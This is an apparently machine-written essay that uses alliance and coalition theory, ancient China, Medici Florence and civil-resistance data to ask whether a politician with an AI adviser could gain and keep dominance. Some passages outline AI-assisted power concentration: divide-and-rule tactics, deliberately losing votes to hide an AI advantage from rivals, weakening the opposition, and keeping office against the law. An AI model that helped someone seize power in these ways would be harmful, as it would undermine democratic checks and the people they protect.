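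In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. This helps to explain why Canada does not organise alliances against the United States. His four sources of threat have rough equivalents in a parliament:

| Source of threat | For a state | For a party leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Population, wealth, armed forces | Seats, money, members |
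| Proximity | Closeness to other states | Competing for the same voters |
| Offensive power | Ability to invade | Ability to call an early election or change the electoral rules |
| Perceived intent | What others think it wants | What others think she would do with a majority |

William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) gives another reason why winners create their own opponents. If a coalition is dividing a fixed prize, every unnecessary partner takes a share and contributes nothing. Winners who know how everyone will vote should therefore keep just enough partners to win. Riker's examples included the alliances that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and then fell apart once their enemies were defeated.

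Suppose that the Centre governs with the Social Democrats and the Greens. They have 92 seats, 16 more than they need. If the Centre leader drops the Greens, she can share out their ministries and still have exactly 76 votes. But the Conservatives and Greens would together have 74, and a single rebel would cost her the majority. Riker recognised that leaders who are unsure of their votes keep spare partners as insurance. An adviser that predicted every member's vote would make the spare partner look unnecessary, and might tempt her to drop an ally who could then join the opposition. Real politicians often don't form the smallest majority they can, since minority governments and coalitions with spare partners are both common in Europe.

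### How often balancing fails

European history strongly supports Waltz's theory, because coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested the theory on eight cases from other periods and places, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India and early modern East Asia. But they repeatedly found that one state came to dominate its neighbours. The same group also made this argument in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*.

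Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded that at best a weak version of it might survive (*The Balance of Power in the Balance*). Ancient cases of conquest need some care when applied to a parliament. In farming societies, conquered land directly supplied food, taxes and soldiers for the next war, but a party that wins the finance ministry does not acquire its rivals' voters in the same way.

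Even in modern Europe, whether states unite against a leader depends on the kind of power it has. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries states often united against a would-be dominant power within Europe, but much less often against the world's leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory.

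A state can arm itself without other states' agreement, and the great powers have relied more on arming than on alliances. Over the past two centuries, they usually avoided forming alliances to balance against rivals but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances, according to *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015).

### Why threatened rivals stay apart

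The clearest case of rivals failing to unite is ancient China, which Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares with early modern Europe. For more than three centuries after 656 BC, China largely fit Waltz's balance-of-power theory. Five states in turn tried to dominate the others and failed. Then Qin, a weaker state in the west, began reforming its army, taxes and administration in 356 BC. It started 51 of the next 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of those 51. Its victims formed an alliance in response only eight times. By 221 BC, Qin ruled them all.

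Free-riding is one reason for such failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states would each lose 30 points if a fourth became dominant, and that stopping it would take 40 points. No state will give up 40 points to save 30, although together they would save 90. If two of them contribute 20 each, they gain 10 each, while the third gains 30 by doing nothing, so each state would prefer to be the one that stays out.

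Qin's neighbours also recognised the danger late. When Qin began its reforms, it claimed that it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers, which was believable because it had recently lost a lot of land. Another state, Qi, was stronger until about 288 BC, and in 284 an alliance crushed Qi instead of Qin. This left Qin as the obvious threat, but by then several of the others were too weak to stop it. The Centre leader might benefit in the same way from having a larger rival, because people will worry more about the Conservatives' 58 seats than about the Centre's 31.

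States that did recognise the danger could still take a side payment to stay out. In 312 BC, Qin faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, the two strongest states. It promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (one *li* is about half a kilometre) if he broke with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six *li*. Chu launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge while Qi looked on, and lost 600 *li* of its own land.

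Qin could also divide allies who had already defeated it. In 247 BC, an alliance led by a general from the state of Wei beat Qin, which then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and Qin never faced an effective one again. Zhang Yi, a strategist who advised Qin's king, had predicted that opposing coalitions would fail because "even blood brothers fight over money". Qin's six rivals fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

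An advisory AI could have suggested the land offer and the rumour, though Qin's envoys and officials would have had to carry them out. But Hui gives most weight to Qin's reforms, without which it could not have exploited its rivals' divisions. Qin's record shows that a strong state can use divide-and-rule tactics to keep its rivals apart, but not that a weak one could become dominant by these tactics alone.

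Sometimes a threatened state fails to resist a rival because of its own domestic politics. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls it "underbalancing" when states fail to recognise a danger, choose not to react, or respond weakly. He thinks it most likely in divided states whose leaders face domestic political constraints, and his later book of the same name tests this on cases including Britain and France between the world wars. Similarly, a Social Democratic leader might see exactly what the Centre leader was doing but be unable to join the Conservatives to stop her without losing his own job. A good adviser would tell the Centre leader when he was in that position, and she could time her next move accordingly.

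### Winning without an army

All the winners in these studies had visible armies or navies. Someone who wins only by persuasion and favourable deals might cause less alarm. Better terms increase the Centre leader's capability only a little, and may not increase her offensive power at all. Levy and Thompson's sea powers are the nearest historical parallel, because they became very strong while taking little that other great powers regarded as their own.

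She can also manage how others see her intentions. She might let her partners announce the popular policies, promise in writing to leave the electoral law alone, and refuse a ministry she could have won. Losers may blame a poor deal on bad luck or a weak negotiating team, or they may not realise they have lost, like most people with the weaker AI in Anthropic's market experiment.

The case for expecting alarm is that a long run of success is itself a signal. Suppose rivals start with a 5% suspicion that she has some exceptional source of strategy, which would give her an 80% chance of winning each contest, and otherwise think her chance is 50%. After n wins in a row, Bayes' rule gives

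odds that she has it = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.5)ⁿ

Their suspicion rises to 18% after three wins, 36% after five and 85% after ten, even if they know nothing about her adviser. But real rivals would consider other explanations, such as a strong economy or a popular leader, so their suspicion would probably grow more slowly.

She could also slow it by losing on purpose. In this calculation, one loss cancels almost two wins. If she won eight contests out of ten, their suspicion would be only 27%, so conceding two votes she cared little about would hide most of her advantage. Elections for the premiership are harder to concede.

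Once rivals suspect her, her reassurances lose much of their value. Fearon's argument about cheap talk applies, because a leader with dangerous plans and a superb adviser would also sound harmless. The more persuasive they think her adviser is, the less they can learn from what she says about her intentions. They would then have to judge her by what she is able to do, as in Waltz's theory. She could still reassure them by giving up some of her power, such as the right to choose the election date.

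Instead of forming a coalition against her, suspicious rivals could refuse to negotiate in private, ask independent lawyers to check every clause, or consult an AI of their own. Parent and Rosato's finding about great powers suggests that rivals are more likely to copy her than to unite, and a party can subscribe to an AI much faster than Prussia's neighbours could build railways. Each party gains from its own adviser whether or not the others get one, so free-riding is not a problem. Copying would fail if she had exclusive access to a much better system, and her rivals would then have to rely on one another.

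No study isolates a winner whose only growing asset was skill. The voters who turned against AI money in 2026 were reacting to advertisements and data centres they could see, so their reaction is weak evidence of how politicians would respond to an advantage they could only infer. One or two good deals probably wouldn't alarm anyone. A run of public victories is more likely to, especially once she takes office, because control of budgets, appointments and the parliamentary timetable increases her capability and offensive power.

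### Keeping a party out of government

In Sweden, the other parties tried for more than a decade to keep a growing rival from power. The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party with roots in the far right, entered parliament in 2010 with 20 of 349 seats, and the others refused to work with them. They won 49 seats in 2014 and used them to vote down the budget of Stefan Löfven, the Social Democratic prime minister. Six parties from the left and the right then agreed to let whichever bloc was larger pass its budgets.

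The agreement collapsed in 2015, when the Christian Democrats left it. In 2018 the Sweden Democrats won 62 seats. After four months of talks, two centre-right parties let Löfven stay in office, partly to deny the Sweden Democrats any influence. By 2022 the Sweden Democrats had 73 seats and were the second-largest party. Ulf Kristersson became prime minister with their support, in a four-party alliance with 176 seats. A majority is 175, so the alliance needed all four parties, as Riker's principle predicts.

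The other parties excluded the Sweden Democrats most firmly when they were small and gave way when they were large, which contradicts the simple idea that growth provokes opposition. They excluded the party mainly because of what they thought it intended. Its leaders tried to change that perception by announcing "zero tolerance" of racism in 2012 and expelling some members. With each election, the parties on the right also had more to lose by excluding the Sweden Democrats, because they could no longer win a majority without them. The Sweden Democrats still got no ministers in 2022, although the government adopted much of their immigration policy.

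If the Centre leader got a bad reputation, the Conservatives and Social Democrats could keep her out only by governing together from the start. They would do that only if they feared her more than they disliked each other.

### The price of a partner

The Centre leader can try to prevent this by offering one of them a larger share to stay with her. Suppose again that any two of the three large parties can govern together and divide 100 points between them. She governs with the Social Democrats, and the excluded Conservatives offer them 50 points to change sides. To keep the Social Democrats, she has to give them slightly more than 50, which leaves her with slightly less than 50.

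The two parties can always unite without her, so no division can satisfy both. She can only keep one of them on her side and hope that the other can't outbid her.

Now suppose that each of her wins makes the Social Democrats more nervous about what she will do to them next, and that they want five more points each time to stay. After n wins, she keeps

T − B − a × n

points, where T is the total that her coalition divides, B is the other side's offer to her partner, and a is the extra that her partner demands after each win. Here that is 50 − 5n. If she gives up the lead, she returns to being one of three equal parties, worth 33 points on average. Leading her fourth coalition still pays, because she keeps 35 points. In the fifth she would keep 30, so she would do better to stop.

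| Situation | Her share in the first coalition | Coalitions worth leading |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50 | 4 |
| The Conservatives offer 60 instead of 50 | 40 | 2 |
| She reassures her partner, who wants only 2.5 more each time | 50 | 7 |
| Her adviser finds 20 more points, available only under her leadership | 70 | 8 |
| Reassurance and the extra points together | 70 | 15 |

A good adviser could therefore prolong her lead a great deal, above all by finding policies that make the whole coalition better off, but the Conservatives can shorten it by becoming more desperate. If they offered 67 points, she would have no reason to lead even the first coalition. Parties that have long been out of office may well accept such a small share to get back in.

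Her lead always ends in this model because the Social Democrats' fear keeps rising, but that fear could stop rising. If they learned that she kept her promises, and they never asked for more than 15 extra points, she would keep 35 points each time and could go on leading indefinitely. How long she can hold power may depend more on how she treats her partner after winning than on how cleverly she wins.

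She might instead use her office to weaken the Conservatives, for example by cutting public funding for opposition parties, so that they could offer only 40 points. She would then keep 60 in the first coalition. But if the Social Democrats concluded that she might do the same to them, and demanded ten more points after each win instead of five, she could profitably lead only three coalitions, one fewer than if she had left the Conservatives alone.

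## Whether dominance lasts without force behind it

Suppose the Centre leader found a partner whose demands stopped rising, and led successive coalitions for twenty years. She would still depend on the losers, the police and the army accepting each vote. The Medici of Florence are the best-known example of a family that dominated a state for longer than that while rarely holding its highest offices. Cosimo de' Medici led the city from 1434 until his death in 1464. In his whole life he served only three two-month terms in the republic's top post, and he hardly ever made a public speech.

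Other Italian rulers could base their claim to power on a title from the emperor, noble descent, an appointment as the pope's vicar or a record in war. In 1400 his family, the Medici, had none of these, according to a history excerpted by Onleihe (2022), a German library lending service.

### A party with one centre

Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, studied how the Medici overcame the "oligarchs", the old families that had governed Florence since 1382. They used Dale Kent's history of the period to record marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships among 92 leading families. Money doesn't explain the Medici victory. The median family on the Medici side had 20,874 florins and the median oligarch family 21,053. The Medici themselves had about 200,000, but the Strozzi, on the other side, had nearly 300,000.

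The oligarchs had married into one another's families so often that many of them had an equal claim to lead, while most of the Medici's followers had ties to the Medici and few to each other. Families that had married into the Medici typically had marriage ties to only two other families in the data, compared with four to seven for the in-laws of leading oligarchs.

The Medici also kept different kinds of supporter apart. They married into old patrician families from other parts of the city, and did business in their own neighbourhood with "new men", whose families had only recently become eligible for office. Their home quarter accounted for 14% of their marriages and 59% of their business ties. The patricians despised the new men and seldom met them. A follower who wanted to rebel would have struggled to find another follower he trusted, and he needed the Medici to reach the rest of the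 elite.

Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo did not design this party. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the oligarchs refused to marry their children to families that had collaborated with the rebels, so the Medici had to look for in-laws among other outcasts. In the 1420s, wars with Milan and Lucca brought ruinous taxes, and new men begged their patrician neighbours for protection. The oligarchs had agreed to keep new men down, and only the Medici helped. Cosimo seems to have noticed only during the wars how powerful his following was, which makes him a less convincing example of strategic genius than his reputation suggests.

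Nobody in Florence could see the whole network. An AI adviser could map the Centre leader's network from company registers, membership lists and voting records, and show her which factions are connected only through her. But it could not give her the ties the Medici built through forty years of marriages, and her followers can easily find one another online. The map of Florence may also make the Medici party look more centred on the family than it was, because Kent identified its supporters mainly from their letters to and from the family.

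### Moves that could mean several things

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style "robust action", meaning moves that served several purposes at once and committed him to none of them. During the wars he lent the city a large part of his bank's money. The loans paid above-average interest, earned him a place on the committee that managed the city's debts, and made him look like the city's rescuer. His enemies could not tell which of these he wanted most, and Padgett and Ansell doubt that he ranked them himself.

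He was equally hard to read in person. People who pleaded with him for help usually left with a polite promise to look into it. When a colleague, Neri Capponi, asked him to speak plainly, Cosimo told Capponi to learn his language.

People accept the judgements of a regime's founder more readily if they think he is impartial, but he looks less impartial each time he openly pushes for what he wants. Cosimo eased this problem by mostly waiting for requests and granting the ones that suited him. His opponents had to make the first open move, so they looked like the aggressors.

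Schelling's buyer gained by binding himself to one price, and such a commitment can win most of the surplus in a single deal. But someone who expects decades of unpredictable contests has more reason to keep his options open, and Cosimo gained by never committing himself to anything. An adviser could check which options each of the Centre leader's statements would close off and how each group of supporters would read it.

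It would be harder to keep those groups from comparing what they had heard. New men thought Cosimo was on their side, while his patrician in-laws could believe he was only using the new men. But the Centre's farmers and city members would read the same interview the next morning.

### Exile and the bags of names

In September 1433, with the wars over, the government arrested Cosimo and then banished him. By his own account, he bribed two officials while in prison. He had already moved much of his money out of Florence, some of it to Venice, where he spent most of his exile.

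Florence chose its government, the Signoria, by drawing names every two months from bags of eligible candidates. The oligarchs made the serious mistake of leaving too many of Cosimo's supporters in the bags, and a year later the draw produced a Signoria friendly to him. On 26 September 1434 the oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, told his allies to bring armed men to a square and seize the government palace. Only some came, and after looking around and consulting one another, they began to drift away. The Medici's supporters quickly joined the Signoria in the palace, although Cosimo was still in Venice. There was no battle, and the government recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies.

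Cosimo therefore returned without fighting partly because his supporters were ready to fight. The network decided which side's men turned up.

From then on, his allies dominated the committees that filled the bags, and for long periods these committees put in only a few names for each post. The Signoria had nine members and needed six votes for a decision. A simplified calculation of how much this control helped him assumes that each draw is independent and that the chance of a seat going to an opponent equals the opponents' share of the names.

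| Opponents' share of the names | Chance that they win six seats in one draw | In a year (six draws) | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 83% | Almost certain |
| 30% | 2.5% | 14% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.006% | 0.04% | 1% |

With 30% of the names eligible for office, the Medici's opponents would probably have waited several years for a friendly Signoria, but they would almost certainly have got one. Cutting their share to 10% made the regime safe for a generation. Cosimo's social skill helped him gain control over eligibility, but that control was a legal power, and it protected him even in years when he persuaded nobody.

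### Soldiers in the square

By the mid-1450s many citizens wanted to return to ordinary draws, and the regime relaxed its control. In 1458, with opposition growing in the city's councils, Cosimo's ally Luca Pitti called a general assembly of citizens. Soldiers and armed supporters surrounded the square, and the assembly approved a commission that restored the regime's control of the bags.

The Medici's most important outside protector was Francesco Sforza, a mercenary commander who made himself duke of Milan in 1450. Cosimo's bank had lent Sforza money for years. In 1450, in one of his few long public arguments, Cosimo debated Capponi over whether Florence should drop its alliance with Venice for one with Milan. Cosimo won, and the family gained an ally who commanded an army.

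His son Piero needed that friend in 1466, when Pitti, Dietisalvi Neroni, Agnolo Acciaiuoli and Niccolò Soderini tried to end the family's dominance. The first three came from families that Padgett and Ansell place in the Medici party of 1434, so the isolation that had once kept the family's lieutenants from revolting no longer did. Piero brought armed men into the city and called on Milan for troops. Pitti changed sides, and the other leaders went into exile.

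In 1478 members of the Pazzi, a rival banking family, attacked Piero's sons during Mass, with support from people close to the pope. They killed Giuliano and wounded Lorenzo. One of the Pazzi then rode through the streets calling on the people to rise for liberty, but the crowd sided with the Medici. Here popular support mattered more than soldiers. The pope and the king of Naples then went to war with Florence, and Lorenzo sailed to Naples and negotiated a peace. This is perhaps the family's best example of persuasion succeeding under threat. But at home Lorenzo went about with an armed guard from then on.

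Lorenzo's son, also called Piero, inherited the network, the bank and the control of offices. In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy, encouraged by Milan, whose ruler was now Sforza's son Ludovico. Piero gave Charles several of Florence's fortresses without permission. The government shut him out of its palace, a crowd gathered against him, and he fled. His network and his few hundred soldiers could not save him once most of the city had turned against him.

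The Medici came back in 1512, after a Spanish army had sacked the nearby town of Prato. Florence expelled them again in 1527, but in 1530 the emperor's army took the city after a ten-month siege and restored them. Two years later Alessandro de' Medici became duke, and his successors ruled until 1737. The family held power for sixty years through consent, rigged eligibility for office and borrowed soldiers, and for two centuries once it had a title, a fortress and its own troops.

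### The unarmed prophet

Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince*, written in 1513, that a new ruler who relies on persuasion alone will fail. It is easy to persuade people of something, he wrote, but hard to keep them persuaded, so a ruler must be able to compel them when they stop believing.

His modern example was Girolamo Savonarola, a friar from Ferrara whose sermons made him the most influential man in Florence after 1494. Savonarola could hold no office there and commanded no soldiers. He helped persuade the city to create a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens, and thousands of people gave up their luxuries at his urging. In 1497 the pope excommunicated him, and over about a year he lost most of his power. In April 1498 a friar from a rival order challenged his side to a trial by fire. When it never took place, the crowd felt cheated, and the next day a mob stormed Savonarola's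 convent, ending what power he had left. The government hanged him that May.

Savonarola is close to a pure test of social skill without force. His career shows that a great persuader can change a state's constitution but can also lose support quickly. The Great Council still lasted fourteen years after his death, until the Spanish army came. An institution can outlast its founder because many other people have an interest in keeping it.

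Machiavelli's rule is too simple. Christianity spread for almost three centuries without an army, although it became dominant in the Roman empire only after emperors had adopted it. Weapons didn't guarantee success either. The citizen militia that Machiavelli organised for Florence fled at Prato.

### Why armed men obey

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume was struck by how easily a few people govern many. He argued that the governed are always stronger if they act together, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals, he wrote, must lead his own guards by their opinion. These opinions included the belief that government is beneficial and that the ruler has a right to govern.

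If Hume is right, every ruler has to persuade someone, and Machiavelli's armed prophets differ from unarmed ones mainly in whom they have persuaded. A ruler can pay and promote a few thousand soldiers, so their loyalty is usually easier to keep than that of a whole city.

Soldiers also care what other soldiers will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this in 1978, using rioters as his main example. Suppose a hundred soldiers are guarding a palace. One will go home whatever the others do, another will go if one has gone, a third if two have gone, and so on, so all hundred leave. But if the second soldier waits until two others have gone, only the first leaves. Albizzi's men seem to have behaved like this in 1434, each watching to see whether the rest would stay.

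A persuader who changed the right soldier's mind could therefore save a government or bring it down without weapons. An adviser would struggle to tell the Centre leader which soldier that is, because people considering desertion hide it from their officers and may not know how many others would have to leave before they did.

### When allies dare not turn on each other

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled a harsher setting in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling group has a certain strength, and any coalition with more than half of the group's total strength can eliminate everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later. A group is stable only if it contains no smaller group that is itself stable and strong enough to take over.

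In their example, three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them are strong enough to eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of what was left, and could eliminate the other. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses, so all three survive. Small changes in strength can lead to very different results:

| Strengths | Who survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
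| 3, 4, 5 | All three | In any pair, the weaker partner would be next |
| 4, 4, 5 | The two with 4 | Neither can overpower the other |
| 3, 5, 5 | The two with 5 | Neither can overpower the other |
| 3, 4, 8 | The one with 8 | It is stronger than the other two together |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | Together they outweigh 10, and they are stable without it |

The last row resembles a counter-coalition, because the strongest player loses to allies who have no reason to turn on one another afterwards. In the second row, the weakest player becomes safe by gaining a single unit, which makes it as strong as its partner. An adviser who explained this to a weak politician would be giving valuable advice. But even an eloquent adviser can't persuade a player with a strength of 3 to join a player with 4 against the third if the weaker one understands that its ally could then defeat it. Bostrom's sixty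 conspirators have the same problem. If everybody had a good adviser, fewer people would join such alliances, and ruling groups might last longer.

The model leaves out much of politics. It assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strength and that losers never return. But Cosimo returned after a year, and a party that falls out of government keeps its seats in parliament.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys more recent work on the dangers dictators face, including palace coups, the collapse of their support coalition and mass protest. These dangers help explain why dictators put loyal people in jobs that need competent ones. An AI adviser might make this less damaging, because a ruler could appoint a mediocre loyalist and let the system supply the competence. If so, advice could help a ruler who already has force behind them keep it.

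### Campaigns without weapons

Protest movements provide the best statistical evidence on whether unarmed people can defeat armed ones. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

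Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers and officials find it easier to change sides when protesters are not trying to kill them. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*, Chenoweth listed loyalty shifts among security forces and other elites as one of four things a campaign needs.

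The data support part of this. Where governments used violence against a campaign, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled its chances of success. These defections occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. But Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect of nonviolent methods on the likelihood of defections. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. In some of these, officials or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as happened in several of the revolutions of 1989.

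The comparison probably overstates how well nonviolence works. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data omit movements that governments crushed too early for anyone to record. People may also choose peaceful protest where a government already looks weak.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since 2010. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded since then, compared with 8% of violent ones. Nonviolent revolutions are still more likely to succeed than violent ones, and the ratio between their success rates has grown. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline to cleverer governments and to changes in the movements themselves, which have become smaller on average and may rely too much on street demonstrations.

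Greater brutality seems a less likely cause, because mass killings of nonviolent protesters became less common. Governments or their supporters did use lethal violence against a larger share of nonviolent campaigns, 92% after 2007 compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest.

These campaigns are encouraging evidence that a politician with an adviser can win, but only weak evidence that their dominance would last without force. The campaigns needed large numbers of people, which few politicians can mobilize, and most aimed to remove a ruler. Those who replaced the ruler usually took over the police and army as well.

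### Whether persuading armed people counts

A politician who persuades armed people to stay in their barracks while a crowd fills the square removes force from the contest, and the crowd wins because nobody will shoot at it. If she instead persuades them to guard her palace, arrest her opponents or stand around an assembly while it votes, she gains armed backing, even if they never fire a shot. Cosimo had such backing in 1458, and Lorenzo could rely on it for most of his rule.

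Social skill can therefore be enough to win control of force, which Machiavelli's contrast between armed and unarmed prophets obscures. But dominance won this way still depends on force. The Medici could rig the bags from which officeholders' names were drawn for decades because their opponents knew Milanese troops would come if they rebelled. A ruler in this position must also keep persuading the people who supply the force. Milan's support helped to save Piero in 1466, but in 1494 Milan encouraged the invasion that ruined his grandson. Bismarck likewise lost power when his king no longer wanted him.

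The Centre leader is in a better position than any of them while she keeps to the law, because the police will obey her government even if they have no personal loyalty to her. If she refused to leave office, an adviser might help her persuade the police commanders to stay on her side, but they could change their minds the following week. Weapons built to obey only her, which Forethought fears, would remove that risk by replacing the people whose opinion Hume thought every ruler needed.
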